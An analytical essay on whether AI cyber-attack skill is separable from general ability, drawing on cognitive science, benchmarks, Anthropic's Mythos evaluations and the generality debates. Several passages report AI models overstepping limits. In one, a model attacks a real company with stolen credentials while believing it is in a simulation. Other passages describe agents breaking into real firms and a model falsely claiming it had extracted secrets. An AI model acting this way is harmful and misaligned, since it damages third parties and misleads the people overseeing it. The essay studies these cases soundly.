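# Whether AI Capability Divides into Separate Skills: The Case of Cyber Operations

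## What it means for a skill to be separable

An AI system that can break into computer networks can usually also write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. Researchers disagree about how much the first skill depends on the others. Some think a system cannot be very skilled at cyber operations (multi-step attacks on computer systems) without general ability. Others think developers build skills one at a time, so a system could be very good at attacks but a poor judge of almost everything else. A more specific question is whether a system that lacks a very basic ability, such as telling a real company from a fictional one, could still carry out a sophisticated attack.

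In a 2026 hacking test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on the open internet and used stolen credentials to enter a real company's systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). While doing so, the model maintained in its written reasoning that the internet around it was a simulation. Perhaps it could not tell the real internet from a copy and attacked competently anyway, which would suggest that attacking does not require that ability. Or perhaps it had the ability and did not apply it, in which case we learn much less from the incident about how abilities fit together. Choosing between these readings depends on what counts as having an ability, and also on what "separable" means, since people use the word in at least four senses.

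In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main obstacle to cyberattacks having strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. If cyber skill can exist without general ability, a narrow system could also ease the shortage, and a government that watched only the most generally able systems might not notice.

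### Models and their tests

A language model is a program that takes in text as a list of small units and scores every unit that might come next. Repeating that step produces sentences, computer code or commands. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or tasks. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever scored well. To act on other computers, a model also needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, divides its work and checks its output.

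A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that every benchmark leaves some gap between what it measures and the ability people care about in use. The size of this gap varies among cyber tests. Some consist only of questions about security. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a whole attack. A model might answer security questions well but have no practical hacking skill, or complete each short exercise but lose track of a longer attack on a range.

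### The stages of a cyber operation

In outline, an attacker finds a target, finds a weakness in it, exploits the weakness, moves onward through the network and reaches an objective. Security specialists call a weakness in software a vulnerability, and a working method of taking advantage of it an exploit. They also divide the sequence more finely. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, organise their tests at Google DeepMind around a seven-stage chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

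1. reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target;
2. weaponization, or preparing the malicious code;
3. delivery of that code to the target;
4. exploitation of a vulnerability;
5. installation, which gives the attacker a lasting foothold;
6. command and control, a channel for directing the captured machine;
7. actions on objectives, such as copying documents.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts attackers' behaviour by purpose. The version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 purposes for attacks on organisations, one more than before, because MITRE split "defense evasion" into "stealth", which means passing for normal activity, and "defense impairment", which means breaking the security mechanisms themselves. The two plausibly require different abilities, since an attacker who wants to pass for normal has to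 know what normal activity looks like on that network, while disabling a mechanism may take only technical knowledge.

The whole sequence is uneven in the same way. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 instances of AI involvement in real cyber incidents. The uses they list include exploiting routers, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, and picking out sensitive documents from large stores of data. The last two are close to ordinary office work. So "cyber skill" is a collection of skills, some of which may depend more on general ability than others.

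### Three kinds of real-world discrimination

Real-world discrimination means telling apart things that matter in the world. It too is a bundle, and three parts of it need separate names.

Everyday discrimination covers perception and common sense, such as recognizing what an object is or knowing which country a city is in and whether a firm exists. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) collects such failures from older systems. An image classifier labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow, and a program that had beaten champion quiz players placed Toronto in the United States.

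Technical discrimination is part of the work itself. An attacker has to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, or a working password from an invented one.

Situational discrimination is the ability to judge the situation as a whole: whether a network is live or part of a test, and whether its owner has agreed to the attack.

An attack depends on these kinds of discrimination to different degrees. An attacker probably couldn't get far without any technical discrimination, although the target's responses provide some of it, since a wrong password fails. Everyday discrimination matters for writing a convincing fraudulent email but hardly at all for attacking a router. Situational discrimination may not directly help the attack succeed, because an exploit that works on a machine works whether or not the attacker believes the machine is real. A failure of one kind is therefore poor evidence about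 the others.

### Four senses of "separable"

Someone who says that cyber skill is separable from general ability may mean that scores on the two vary independently across models, so that a model's score on a cyber test is a poor predictor of its score on a general one. This is separability of scores, and researchers can check it by testing many models on both.

They may instead mean that a developer can train one skill without the other. This is a claim about how systems acquire skills, and it could be false even if scores on the two skills looked independent.

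In a third sense, two skills are separable in the network if an engineer can remove one from a finished model without harming the other. Unlearning is further training that aims to do this for a chosen skill or body of knowledge.

Finally, the claim may be about the task rather than any particular kind of system. The task is separable if something can do it without the other ability, even a set of narrow programs that each do one part.

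A task can be separable from a skill even if the two are difficult or impossible to separate in training. A pocket calculator multiplies without any language, yet a teacher could hardly teach a class to multiply without using words. Similarly, simple programs have long guessed passwords without common sense, but this does not show that a developer could train a language model to run a whole attack without the model also acquiring common sense.

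### The logic of dissociation

A dissociation occurs when a system has one ability and lacks another. Psychologists developed reasoning from dissociations for patients with brain injuries, and *Double Dissociation*, by the philosopher Davies, retells one of its early successes. In the 1960s, the dominant theory of memory was that new material reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. Then Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice studied KF, a man with a severe head injury. Given two digits, KF could repeat only the first, but he could commit new material to long-term memory normally, a pattern Shallice had called theoretically impossible when Warrington first described it.

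One patient could be such strong evidence because a single clear case of A without B refutes the claim that A requires B. Cases in which A and B occur together cannot establish the claim, however many there are, because abilities go together for many reasons. Davies gives the example of two functions located near each other in the brain, which one injury is likely to damage together. With AI models, the common cause may be money, since a developer that can afford more computing power and better data can improve hacking and common sense in the same year, even if neither requires the other. The same doubt would apply to a general factor, meaning a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in test scores.

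The case must be clear, though, and it refutes only the claim it contradicts. KF's injury affected one store, for things heard and spoken. The theories his case supported kept short-term memory but allowed information to reach long-term memory without passing through that store. Similarly, a model that attacks well but cannot tell a live network from a test would refute the claim that attacking requires situational discrimination, but it would not affect the claim that attacking requires technical discrimination.

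Succeeding at one task and failing at another may only mean that the second is harder. Davies takes from Shallice the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has two reading systems, since rare words are simply harder. In the cyber puzzle, the machine succeeds at the task people find hard and fails at the one they find easy. That human ranking can't rule out the same explanation, because what is easy for people is a bad guide to what is easy for a machine. Firestone mentions machines that solved college-level mathematics problems but could fail at adding a row of seven ones.

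Shallice also worked out a precaution for comparing two systems. They can have opposite strengths even when both skills depend on one shared resource, so this pattern does not show that the skills are separate. Suppose hacking and common sense draw on the same resource, and neither score ever falls as the resource grows. Model A has plenty of it and scores 90 on hacking and 70 on common sense, while model B has little and scores 10 and 30. One resource can explain all four scores if hacking falls faster than common sense when the resource runs short. It cannot explain a crossing, in which A beats B at hacking and B beats A at common sense, because each model would need more of the resource than the other. A crossing therefore rules out a single resource, provided the differences are too large to be noise.

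Even a crossing does not show that the two skills occupy separate parts of a system. Davies treats that step as an inference to the best explanation, and other explanations are possible. Two people may have blind spots in different places, so that each sees where the other cannot, but nobody supposes that each patch of the visual field has its own mechanism. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?*, challenges the inference with two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to older work in which artificial neural networks produced the pattern without having separable components in any strong sense. An engineer may therefore be unable to remove one skill and leave the other intact, even if the scores for the two are independent.

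The brain-injury reasoning also depends on assumptions that do not hold for AI models. Neuropsychologists assume that healthy people share one mental structure and that injury only removes parts of it, but two models from different companies are not damaged copies of a common original. A crossing between two such models is good evidence that scores on the skills are separable, but weaker evidence about which skills could be removed from either model.

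### Having an ability and using it

Showing a dissociation requires showing that an ability is missing, and a failed test alone does not show that. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence (what a creature knows or can do) from performance (what it does on a particular occasion). Firestone's example is an infant who drops a favourite toy as if ignorant of gravity. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows in which objects floated without support, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. They had some grasp of falling objects but lacked the motor control to act on it. A better test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but they may have the wrong vocal tract for it, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

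Harding and Sharadin propose that an AI model has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (their scare quotes). *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a more mechanical definition. A capability is present if the model's average score, over a range of questions and ways of asking them, stays significantly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities from absent ones. Prompting or steering (intervening in the model's internal activity while it runs) can draw out a latent capability. An absent capability needs new training, and only this kind of absence counts as a dissociation.

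A model can also succeed at a task without having the skill the task is meant to test. Harding and Sharadin imagine telling a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asking it for the sum of 23 and 34. Its answer is correct but is no evidence that it can add. Passing a hacking exercise is similarly weak evidence of hacking skill if the model passed because its training data contained the published solution. A dissociation requires that a model has skill A but lacks skill B, so the evidence that it has A needs checking as carefully as the evidence that it lacks B.

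One also has to decide what counts as the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core function and treat the software around it mostly as background conditions, but they allow that sufficiently complex scaffolding makes a new model. For example, a model that cannot tell real flaws from false alarms lacks technical discrimination, but it could be combined with a harness that runs every suspected flaw to see whether it works, and the two together would have that skill. Whether this is a dissociation depends on whether the system is the model alone or the model with its harness.

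Anthropic later tested whether Mythos 5 could tell real systems from simulated ones, an ability it had seemed to lack during the incident. Anthropic showed separate instances of the model the outputs it had received, one at a time and without context, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. The comparison is not quite even, because the separate instances were asked directly and the working model had to raise the question unprompted. Still, the 79% result shows that the model did not lack the ability altogether, so the incident is not a clean case of hacking skill without situational discrimination. It is more useful as evidence about separability of the task, because the attack continued for hours while that ability had little visible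 effect on what the model did.

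## The case that cyber skill comes with general ability

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI does not endorse the deep view and reads its own data as slight evidence for the contingent one.

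If the deep view holds for cyber operations, developers could not build a model that is excellent at attacks and mediocre at everything else, or keep a model's attack skill low while improving its other abilities.

### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic came close to asserting the deep view in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They called the skills "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and said the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

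They support this with a test that Anthropic regularly runs on its models. It uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that automatically searches for bugs. The model tries to crash this software, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Anthropic grades the worst crash on a five-tier severity scale. Tier 1 is a basic crash, and tier 5 is a complete takeover of the program's control flow, which lets the attacker decide what the program does next.

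Two slightly older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100. Each produced one crash at tier 3 and nothing above it. Mythos Preview produced 595 minor crashes at tiers 1 and 2, at least twice as many as either older model, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also achieved ten full takeovers, all on fully patched software, while the older models achieved none. The increase was even sharper in a test on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times, though in a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual protections.

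A general improvement could produce a jump like this. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the exploit in about 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it in about 35%. The second model needn't have gained any skill specific to hacking. But training aimed directly at exploits would also raise the success rate per step and produce the same results, so the crash test can measure the size of the gain but can't identify its cause.

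Memorised answers are a less likely explanation. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview known Linux vulnerabilities, it sometimes drew on published walkthroughs, which is one reason they prefer to test models on flaws nobody has reported. The models also needed little specialised help. To find such flaws, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a short prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability in the program. Two months earlier, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 unknown vulnerabilities with standard analysis tools and no specialised instructions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The skill evidently came from the models rather than the prompts, but these results don't show how the models acquired it.

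Some evidence from outside Anthropic also fits the deep view. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates cyber tasks by how long a human expert would need for them. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general from the results of METR, a research non-profit. One ability driving both would explain why the rates are so close, but so would heavy investment in both. The two kinds of task also overlap, since exploiting software is partly software engineering.

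### What an attack requires

Another argument that cyber skill comes with general ability is that hacking requires abilities that are not specific to it. An attacker has to read someone else's code, plan many steps ahead, notice when a step has failed and try another, and anticipate what the defenders will see.

Finding vulnerabilities also takes broad knowledge of software. According to *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (Thomas and Erin Ptacek, 2026), vulnerabilities tend to lie outside the obvious security parts of a program, such as password storage, and researchers find them by following outside data through the rest of the program. Top exploit developers therefore learned in detail how software draws fonts, because attackers can feed data to font code. It would be hard to say in advance which knowledge of software a narrow hacking system could do without, and a general model already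 has a great deal of that knowledge.

The reasoning needed to find a security flaw can be ordinary. One flaw that Mythos Preview found, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and took careful reading and some arithmetic to find. The code checked one end of a range of numbers but not the other, which is usually harmless. It also contained a second mistake, which mattered only if a number met two seemingly incompatible conditions, being below one value and above another. Computer arithmetic wraps around when numbers get too far apart, so the missing check let an attacker choose a number that met both conditions.

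Long operations add further demands. An attack on one of AISI's cyber ranges takes 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Even searching for a single exploit requires some general competence. Heelan (2026) points out in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a model can get further by using more computation only if it can process information, react to it and make sensible decisions.

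However, this argument supports a weaker claim than the deep view. It shows that attacks require certain abilities, most of which involve software. A model could read code very well and still not know which country Toronto is in. Heelan also describes the requirement as a baseline, so general ability beyond that level might add little.

A model also needs less judgement of its own when its environment can check its work. Heelan's other condition is a fast and accurate automatic check on whether an exploit works. Carlini and colleagues had such a tool for memory errors, which separates real bugs from imagined ones, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox were genuine. The Ptaceks think exploit research suits language models better than almost any other problem, because its techniques are well documented and its results are easy to test. But if they are right, we should expect models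 to be better at exploits than at most other things, which the deep view does not predict.

Anticipating defenders is probably the cyber skill that depends most on general judgement, but the evidence on it is also the thinnest. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

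### General models against specialised ones

Researchers used to build a separate system for each language task, such as translation or summarising. Then general models, trained mainly to predict the next piece of web text, overtook many of these specialised systems. Epoch AI cites this as a time when AI looked like the deep world.

The Ptaceks expect security to follow the pattern described in "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use more data and computing power keep outperforming methods built on human expertise. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, had imagined a dedicated security agent with many specialised tools. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic instead used a simple script that prompted a general model to look for an exploitable flaw, starting from each file of a project in turn, and then to verify its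 own reports. Almost all of the results held up. One of Thomas Ptacek's colleagues still thinks that people who bring specialised analysis tools will have the advantage.

Epoch AI's example on the other side is AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Much of AlphaGo's strength came from computing power and learning from data, so Sutton's lesson is compatible with very narrow systems. The history of language models shows that a general system can overtake specialised ones, but not that a system has to be general to be good at cyberattacks.

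### Two opposite conclusions

If the deep view is right, attack skill rises and falls with general ability. General ability would then be sufficient for attack skill, so each generally stronger model would also be a stronger attacker. It would also be necessary, so a model with poor general ability couldn't be a serious attacker. Some people who have watched models fail easy questions therefore conclude that the alarm about AI hacking is misplaced.

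Carlini and colleagues draw the first conclusion. They see no reason to think that cyber skill will level off at Mythos Preview, and they expect language models from Anthropic and others to keep improving "along all axes". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise said that more powerful models would come "from us and from others", as Fast Company Middle East reported. Later models have fit this prediction so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step attack as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic later described Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet at cyber tasks. But the same results would be expected under the contingent view, as long as developers keep investing in security skills.

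The opposite conclusion became prominent after Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations in September 2025. Anthropic said the AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that gave everyone else flattery, refusals and hallucinations. His argument is reasonable, because if a model is erratic for the professionals who use it every day, it would be strange for it to become dependable only when criminals use it.

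*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* collects more specific objections from other researchers. In their experience, AI agents could not complete multi-step tasks without human input and were not much more effective than hacking tools that had existed for decades. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". The sceptics' best evidence came from Anthropic itself, which reported that Claude had sometimes invented login credentials or claimed to have extracted secrets that were in fact public. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

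These errors are much more relevant than a failure at a trick question, because they are failures to make technical distinctions during an attack. Even so, the hackers stole sensitive information from several organisations. A rejected password barely slows an attacker when the system can make several requests a second. The claim about multi-step tasks also soon became outdated. In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, though on an undefended network.

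The most explicit version of the argument from easy failures is Moon of Alabama's *Those ‘Scary’ AI Models Are Still Only Slop* (2026), a post on a pseudonymous political blog. The blogger asked the AI system in the search engine DuckDuckGo how many times the letter "e" occurs in "strawberry", and it answered zero. The blogger took this as a sign that language models have faults nobody can correct, wondered why anyone would trust them with anything, and dismissed Mythos Preview's abilities as "amateur level hacking". Separately from the spelling test, the post correctly points out that AISI's simulated networks lacked active defenders, and it suggests that Anthropic withheld the model because the company was short of computing power.

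The inference from the letter count is weak, partly because the system that miscounted was not Mythos Preview. Also, as a reader of the blog replied, a language model's units of text are usually longer than one letter, so it has no direct access to a word's spelling. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that letter-counting errors were still turning up in June 2026, after two years of rapid progress in scientific reasoning and coding. A failure that persists through so much progress is a poor measure of general ability. Someone who holds the deep view can therefore agree that a serious attacker needs general ability and still deny that a miscounted letter shows a lack of it.

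Some of the best-known sceptics base their objections on something other than AI's failures at easy tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with a browser protection switched off, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown* still treats the demonstration as a proof of concept. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the 2025 espionage report on grounds of motive, telling a US senator that people who wanted to capture regulation were manipulating the senator.

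The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees that language models are unreliable but thinks this makes them more dangerous. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, written after several AI agents broke into real companies' systems in the summer of 2026, he argues that a language model produces plans that look plausible but that a sensible person might not follow. A junior engineer asked to hack a test server would know that stealing the answers defeats the purpose. If Newport is right, a model can be good at hacking and still have poor judgement, which can lead it to attack the wrong target.

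### What "not explicitly trained" leaves open

Anthropic's statement about Mythos Preview is the most direct evidence that cyber skill comes with general ability, but its strength depends heavily on what "explicitly" means. Anthropic credits general improvements, including in code. Training a model to write good code can include a lot of practice at finding and fixing bugs, and many vulnerabilities are bugs that an attacker can reach. A developer could therefore leave out every exercise labelled as hacking and still give a model thousands of exercises that teach much of the same skill.

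Anthropic has worked to improve a model's cyber skills before. *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the hacking skills of Anthropic's models as "byproducts" of building useful assistants, but it also says that the company assigned a small research team to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities, repairing them and testing simulated infrastructure for weaknesses. Sonnet 4.5 then matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model only two months older, on many cyber tests. The team avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation, but Carlini and colleagues say that what helps a model repair flaws also helps it exploit them.

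Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer*, online by January 2026, sought engineers for a "Cybersecurity RL" (reinforcement learning) team. Their work on secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities would go into production training runs. The advertisement shows that Anthropic was already planning to use security exercises in its ordinary training before it announced Mythos Preview, but it doesn't name the models concerned, so it can't show that Mythos Preview had such training.

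*The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* attributes models' exploitation skill partly to their initial training text, which includes many published solutions to capture-the-flag exercises, along with research papers and conference talks. A model can therefore be trained on most of what hackers have published without anyone explicitly training it to hack.

The crash test compared finished models that differed in many ways at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain came from security-like practice. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, suspects that most of it did, and that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to have serious reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence.

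## The case that skills are built one at a time

Epoch AI describes a contingent world in which a developer has to do completely unrelated work to improve each ability, and every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for". A model's hacking skill would then reflect what its developer put into hacking, and we could infer little from it about the model's other abilities.

Developers' spending gives this view some support. They invest heavily in specialised training data, including reinforcement learning exercises for particular industries, and Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than its benchmark scores. If practice at one task improved all the others, buying exercises for each industry would be largely wasteful. But Epoch AI leaves open the possibility that developers buy them because specialised practice improves other skills too.

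### Hacking as a training exercise

Beren explains how Anthropic could have built Mythos Preview's cyber skill in this way. Reinforcement learning works especially well when a program can check the model's answers automatically, and Beren considers cyberattacks an almost perfect case. The web is full of free software to practise on, and judging whether an attack succeeded is much easier than devising one. Anthropic already had harnesses and sandboxes (sealed-off computers for practice) from training its models to program. It also regularly tested its models' hacking for safety reasons, and could easily have turned those tests into training exercises.

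The evidence that skills are built one at a time is that Mythos Preview improved unevenly. Its gains were huge in cyber tasks, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas, and older models still beat it at some things. In Beren's experience, scaling up the initial training brings broad but modest gains, while a spike in a single skill usually comes from data and exercises aimed at that skill. Similar spikes had appeared in competition mathematics and programming the year before.

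The gains seem to have been uneven even within cyber skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building, and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months). Epoch AI could not establish a similar jump in finding vulnerabilities. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, after Anthropic gave selected companies early access to the model. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so the companies may just have searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

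One would expect training on exploits to produce a jump concentrated in exploits. However, scores on benchmarks for finding flaws in source code were already near the maximum, so those benchmarks could have missed a jump in that skill. Beren also calls the essay highly speculative and claims no inside information. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for these skills.

Even on Beren's account, hacking depends on other abilities. In reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. A model whose attacks succeed once in a million tries will almost certainly have no successes in 10,000 attempts. If it succeeds once in a hundred tries, it will have about 100 successes to learn from. Beren thinks Anthropic's models succeeded often enough to learn because they already had programming skill.

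Beyond that point, the supply of good exercises, rather than model size, would limit progress. Beren therefore expected in April 2026 that existing open models, which anyone can download and train further, could reach similar cyber skill within a year. An older open model that matched Mythos Preview after further training only on attacks would strongly support the contingent view. A newer open model that matched it would be weaker evidence, since its general ability would probably have improved too.

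### Two kinds of narrow machine

Yudkowsky (2017) recounts in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of the Go program, became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a definite winner, so the program could generate as many practice games as it needed and score each one without error. It needed no knowledge of the world to master a game that people had long considered a test of deep thought.

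In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist recalls that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. He says experienced AI researchers look at a success like AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that made the problem easier. A computer network is much less tidy than a Go board, so cyber operations probably allow fewer such assumptions.

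The Cyber Grand Challenge is a closer precedent. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in August 2016. Seven fully automatic systems spent more than eight hours finding flaws in one another's software and patching their own. DARPA (2016) says the organisers wrote the software for the event, so nobody had analysed it before. A system called Mayhem won. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues, 2017) reports that the machines found and exploited flaws in 20 of the 82 programs.

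Mechanical Phish, the third-placed system, began by feeding a program the word "fuzz", then changed the input at random and built on the changes that reached new parts of the code. When random changes stopped reaching new code, a second component traced the program's path, expressed the conditions along it as equations, and solved them for an input that would send the program down a different path. If the program crashed, other components checked whether the crash could become an exploit, tried to build one, and tested it.

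Mechanical Phish could find and exploit software flaws without knowing anything about the world. It could make some technical distinctions, since it checked its exploits, but no everyday ones.

These systems could not work out what a program was for. A game, for example, may contain code that runs only when the player wins. Mechanical Phish could push the program down one new branch at a time, but it could not recognise winning as the goal. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues therefore recruited people without hacking skills, many of them through an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to use the programs in ways that triggered new behaviour. The system then built on their input. Across 85 programs, the number of bugs found rose from 36 to 56. Hacking evidently did not require an ordinary understanding of software, but that understanding helped a great deal.

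The contest also left out most of a cyber operation. The organisers gave the machines their targets, so there was no reconnaissance, and the machines did not have to move through a company's network or persuade anyone to open a file. The programs ran on a toy operating system with only seven system calls, the requests a program can make to the operating system. Mayhem later competed against expert human teams, and DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said that any finish except last would be shocking. The contest shows that some central steps of an attack can be separated from world knowledge, but it did not test whether the whole sequence can.

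### Jagged intelligence

Language models know far more about the world than Mechanical Phish did, but their abilities are still uneven. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, named this pattern "jagged intelligence". O'Toole's *Phrase* (2026), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term to a post of 25 July 2024. Karpathy's example was that leading models could solve complex mathematics problems but fail to identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. A 2023 paper co-written by Ethan Mollick had already described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI does some tasks easily and fails at others that seem about as hard.

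Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood, The Indian Express reports. The contrast helps explain why people so readily take a model's silly mistakes as evidence that it lacks harder skills. An adult who can break into a browser can almost certainly compare two decimals, so we would rightly doubt that someone who failed at the decimals could do the hacking. That inference relies on abilities having developed together, and a model's abilities may not have.

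Karpathy also explains the unevenness in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026). He argues that benchmarks are, almost by design, tasks whose answers a program can check, which also makes them easy to train on. Development teams, he says, build training exercises close to the benchmarks and "grow jaggies" to cover them. He adds that human intelligence is jagged too, in its own way.

If he is right, we can guess where an attacking model will be strong and where weak. Training can easily reward a working exploit. It does much less to teach a model to tell whether a network is real, because practice networks are nearly always simulations and the model earns the same reward whether or not it identifies them as simulations. A model trained this way could become much better at breaking into systems without becoming any better at situational discrimination.

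The AI researcher François Chollet goes further than Karpathy. He told The Indian Express that AI has no general intelligence, just "a lot of different skills". Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, similarly calls AI "spiky" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview. He therefore warns the US military against waiting for general intelligence while the ability to attack and defend software is already arriving.

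### An older argument about generality

Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over a related question in 2008, in an exchange later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that a few deep insights into how thinking works could make an AI far better at almost everything within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought broad ability came mostly from knowing a great many particular things. Douglas Lenat, a pioneer of self-improving programs, believed that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and he was having people enter common-sense knowledge by hand into a database called Cyc. Hanson defended Lenat's view on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

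Yudkowsky argued that human mental abilities share a strong common factor, the one IQ tests measure. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on Overcoming Bias, that abilities can correlate without any special general mechanism. One possible cause is that people choose similar partners. If people who are good with numbers tend to marry people who are good with words, their children will often inherit both talents, even if the two are unrelated in the brain. Hanson also suggested that abilities may be more useful in combination, or may all draw on a shared resource in brain chemistry, much as an AI model's abilities may all draw on one development budget.

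Yudkowsky later counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, because it used one network where earlier versions had used two, and the simpler program played better. That is a fair point about design, but a simple program that plays one game is weak evidence about what it takes to be good at everything.

Language models partly support both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. Hanson wrongly expected machines to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. A fairly simple learning procedure worked on web text. But the procedure needs an enormous amount of text, which fits his view that breadth comes from content. A retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, reviewed both men's side predictions and judged Hanson's slightly better overall.

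Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, revived the dispute in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun considers human intelligence highly specialised and its apparent generality an illusion. For example, people are terrible at chess compared with machines. Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

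The two disagree less about cyber skill than their tone suggests. A system that can learn anything may still need separate training for each skill. Hassabis's claim about what such systems can learn is therefore compatible with the contingent view of how they learn it.

LeCun and his co-authors also make a stronger claim, that specialists will outperform generalists. Their paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), argues that a system with limited resources does worse at each task as it takes on more of them. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", in which the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its weights in conflicting directions. The paper's main example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built and trained it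 for that job. LeCun and his co-authors don't expect an AI that also folds laundry to match it.

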